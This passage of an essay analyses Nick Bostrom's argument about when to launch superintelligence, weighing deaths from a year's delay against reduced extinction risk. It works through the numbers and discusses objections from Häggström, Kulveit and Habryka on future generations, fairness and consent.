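Bostrom rejects that measure. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim. Kamm need not disagree, because without the treatment both will have lived 30 years when they die.

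In his more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore often recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom says that none of this amounts to a policy recommendation on its own. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could push AI research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and in the LessWrong discussion he said he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He also softened his claim that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, from "clear" in the PDF to "plausible" in the LessWrong version. He labels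 both texts version 1.0 and mentions a future revision.

### What does a year's delay cost?

A simpler argument against delay starts from the number of people who die each day, which Bostrom puts at 170,000.

170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million deaths a year

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75% of people alive

If a successful launch would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay causes as many deaths as a 0.75% risk of extinction does on average. The delay saves lives overall only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. For example, a year's delay would save lives overall if it cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut it only to 19.5%.

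A one-year delay would push the cures back by a year whenever they arrived, so it matters little here if they take years to come. But the calculation assumes that the launch succeeds and that nobody dies afterwards. With a 20% risk of extinction, launching now has only an 80% chance of saving anyone. About 6 million people would also still die each year, even if everyone had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Allowing for both lowers the required reduction in risk to about 0.5 percentage points.

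The calculation also treats every death as equally bad, which makes sense if everyone who dies would otherwise have had 1,400 more years. But suppose success would give the people it saved only ten more years each. The 62 million would gain 620 million years in total, whereas extinction would take about 330 billion years from everyone alive. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. So even if it makes no difference whether people die from AI or ageing, the comparison depends on how many years of life they lose as well as how many people die.

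Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during the first years of waiting. It assumes that everyone has the same risk of dying each year, which must be 1/40, or 2.5%, for people to have 40 years left on average. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a 20% risk of extinction that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the model is eight months. If the annual death rate is instead 1%, which allows for people now alive getting older, the best wait is more than eight years.

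A delay could cause other harms, such as prolonging the period in which war or an engineered pandemic might kill people whom a superintelligence could have protected. These harms would be reasons for an earlier launch, but they are much harder to estimate than the number of people who die each year.

### A selfish reason to be careful

The chance of a very long life also makes it more important to survive. In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen argue that this chance gives individuals a selfish reason to reduce existential risk. If Mara has 40 years ahead of her, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.4 years to her life on average, compared with 14 years if she has 1,400 ahead of her.

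This is consistent with Bostrom's argument. The chance of living 1,400 years gives Mara a reason to accept a high risk if the only alternative is never to launch. It also gives her a reason to wait for a safer launch if she can, provided that she is likely to live long enough.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and Mara has a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year. Waiting a year shortens her life by about 0.002 × 0.8 × 1400 ≈ 2 years on average, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If the man of 80 has a 5% chance of dying in the next year, waiting shortens his life by 56 years on average, and he should wait only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 4 percentage points.

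People who care only about themselves therefore have reason to disagree about when to launch. They may also want to launch sooner than would be best for humanity, because humanity can wait longer than any of its members. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

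### Do people only want to live longer?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and ignores much of what they want. Häggström thinks ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Decker is confident that people would accept some deal of this kind. Neither cites a survey, but if Bostrom is right about the coin toss, people are more cautious than his simplest model implies.

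Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want and that Bostrom's models show what would be good for them. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to taking a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people longer lives.

Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the LessWrong discussion, saying that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider families in his paper. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, so he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

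That may be right about whose interests people care about, but it assumes that they want their relatives to have as many years as possible on average. If Mara wanted only this for Leo, she should accept a 95% risk of his death for a 5% chance that he lives for another 1,400 years. Hardly any parent would agree to that. Most parents care much more about their child growing up than about the child living extra centuries later.

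Bostrom replied that Kulveit's point about the world ending belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written. But people now alive want humanity to survive, and Scheffler's infertility case suggests that many of them want this strongly. Even someone who counts only existing people therefore has a reason to include that desire.

Giving a little weight to humanity's survival could change Bostrom's results considerably. One commenter on LessWrong reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the purely selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years, they can wait 11 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months.

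### What about people who do not exist yet?

On the total view, a longer delay is much easier to justify because people who would never be born count too. If launching a year earlier gave 62 million people 1,400 years each, they would gain about 9 × 10¹⁰ years. On Sagan's estimate, the future contains 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years, so a year's delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.0002 percentage points. The required reduction would be larger if a worthwhile machine civilisation might replace us.

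Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future people while the race to build superintelligence is under way, and can then deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion by saying it follows from one particular view. Bostrom said on LessWrong that working out what one moral view implies is useful because that view may be part of a more plausible combination of views, and that his earlier papers did the same for the view that future people count. This is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but a less convincing defence of his unqualified claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison, because that depends on whose interests we include.

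Oliver Habryka objected in the same discussion that Bostrom's argument implies earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose somebody in 1800 had a machine with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. If people then had 40 years left on average, Bostrom's simplest model implies that they should have switched it on, and we would almost certainly never have existed. We are glad they had no such machine, but a defender of the person-affecting view can reply that our absence would not have been a loss to anyone.

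Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much governments care about future generations. Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on people now alive than on later generations, and often leave those generations in debt. Habryka pointed to climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for centuries. He also thought that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if nobody alive suffered. Bostrom's point shows that governments give future people less weight, but they may still give them some.

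Decker sets future people aside for a different reason. Who is born depends on whether somebody builds AGI, so he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the people born in a world without AGI would accept the gamble. This is the non-identity problem again. The same reasoning would stop us from objecting to a policy that used up the groundwater, so it doesn't seem enough to justify ignoring future people.

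### What if a few people gain and most people die?

Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. If superintelligence were certain to kill nine people in ten and give the tenth 1,400 more years, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, so the formula implies that we should launch it.

If nobody knows who will survive, everyone has the same 10% chance, and a person who wants only to maximise her own expected years could accept those odds. But if we know in advance that the survivors will be the people who own the AI, nine people in ten each lose 40 years and get nothing in return. The separateness of persons is a good reason to object, because the average doesn't show that the people who gain are not the people who lose. Bostrom discusses differences of age, health and wealth, but says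 that broader questions about who would benefit are outside the scope of his paper.

A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it suggested that powerful people could make AI obey only them and keep everyone else in servitude for ever, which might be worse than dying. One reply was that nobody would need servants once machines did all the work better, and that even selfish rich people might help others if it cost them almost nothing. Another reply was that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and machines would not change that.

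To include this in the calculation, suppose there is a 70% chance of 1,400 good years, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of 1,400 years in servitude, each as bad as half a good year is good. The gamble is worth 0.7 × 1,400 − 0.1 × 700 = 910 good years, which is still much more than 40. It becomes a bad gamble if each year in servitude is as bad as seven good years are good. So the objection succeeds only if servitude is very likely or extremely bad, or if it is unfair to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

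### Who gets to decide?

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Even a 60% majority would leave more than three billion people facing a risk they had voted against.

The comparison with surgery illustrates this problem, because a patient normally decides whether to have a heart operation, and a surgeon who operates against his will wrongs him even if the operation improves his chances. Kulveit objected that Bostrom leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that we can study the risks and benefits of an operation to help the patient decide, and can do the same for AI without settling who should decide.

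Decker thinks deontologists would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy, since we all put others at risk every day, for instance by talking to them when we might have the flu. Once we argue about how much risk is too much, he says, we have accepted consequentialism. But someone can think the size of a risk matters without thinking that only the total outcome matters. They could say that Mara may drive to work without asking her neighbours, but may not give them a drug with a 5% chance of killing them, even if it would probably make them live longer.

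### A comet with the same odds

To see which of these objections depend on the cause of death, suppose that a comet is heading for Earth. Its dust will either kill everyone or cure ageing, with the same odds as for the AI. A space agency can let the comet arrive, deflect it permanently, or delay it until scientists find a way to make the dust safer.

Mara would still want Leo to grow up, and humanity's future would still be at risk. If the cure would reach only a few people, everyone else could still complain. So these objections do not depend on a death from AI being worse than a death from comet dust or old age. Neither do the objections about discounting and about other ways to cure ageing.

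The objection about consent is different. People could still complain that the agency was deciding for everyone without asking them. But if it let the comet arrive, it would only be allowing a natural disaster to kill them, whereas the developers of a deadly AI would have created the threat. If killing people is harder to justify than letting them die, the developers need a stronger justification for taking the same risk. They can't answer this objection by saying that Mara would lose no more years than if the comet killed her, because the objection is about what they do to her.

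Suppose, though, that the cause does affect how bad her death is for her, and that being killed by an AI is as bad for Mara as losing another 40 years on top of the 40 she loses anyway. The gamble is then worthwhile for her if

(1 − x) × 1400 − 40x > 40

The highest acceptable risk falls from about 97% to about 94%. If success would give her only 60 years instead of 1,400, that limit falls from 33% to 20%.
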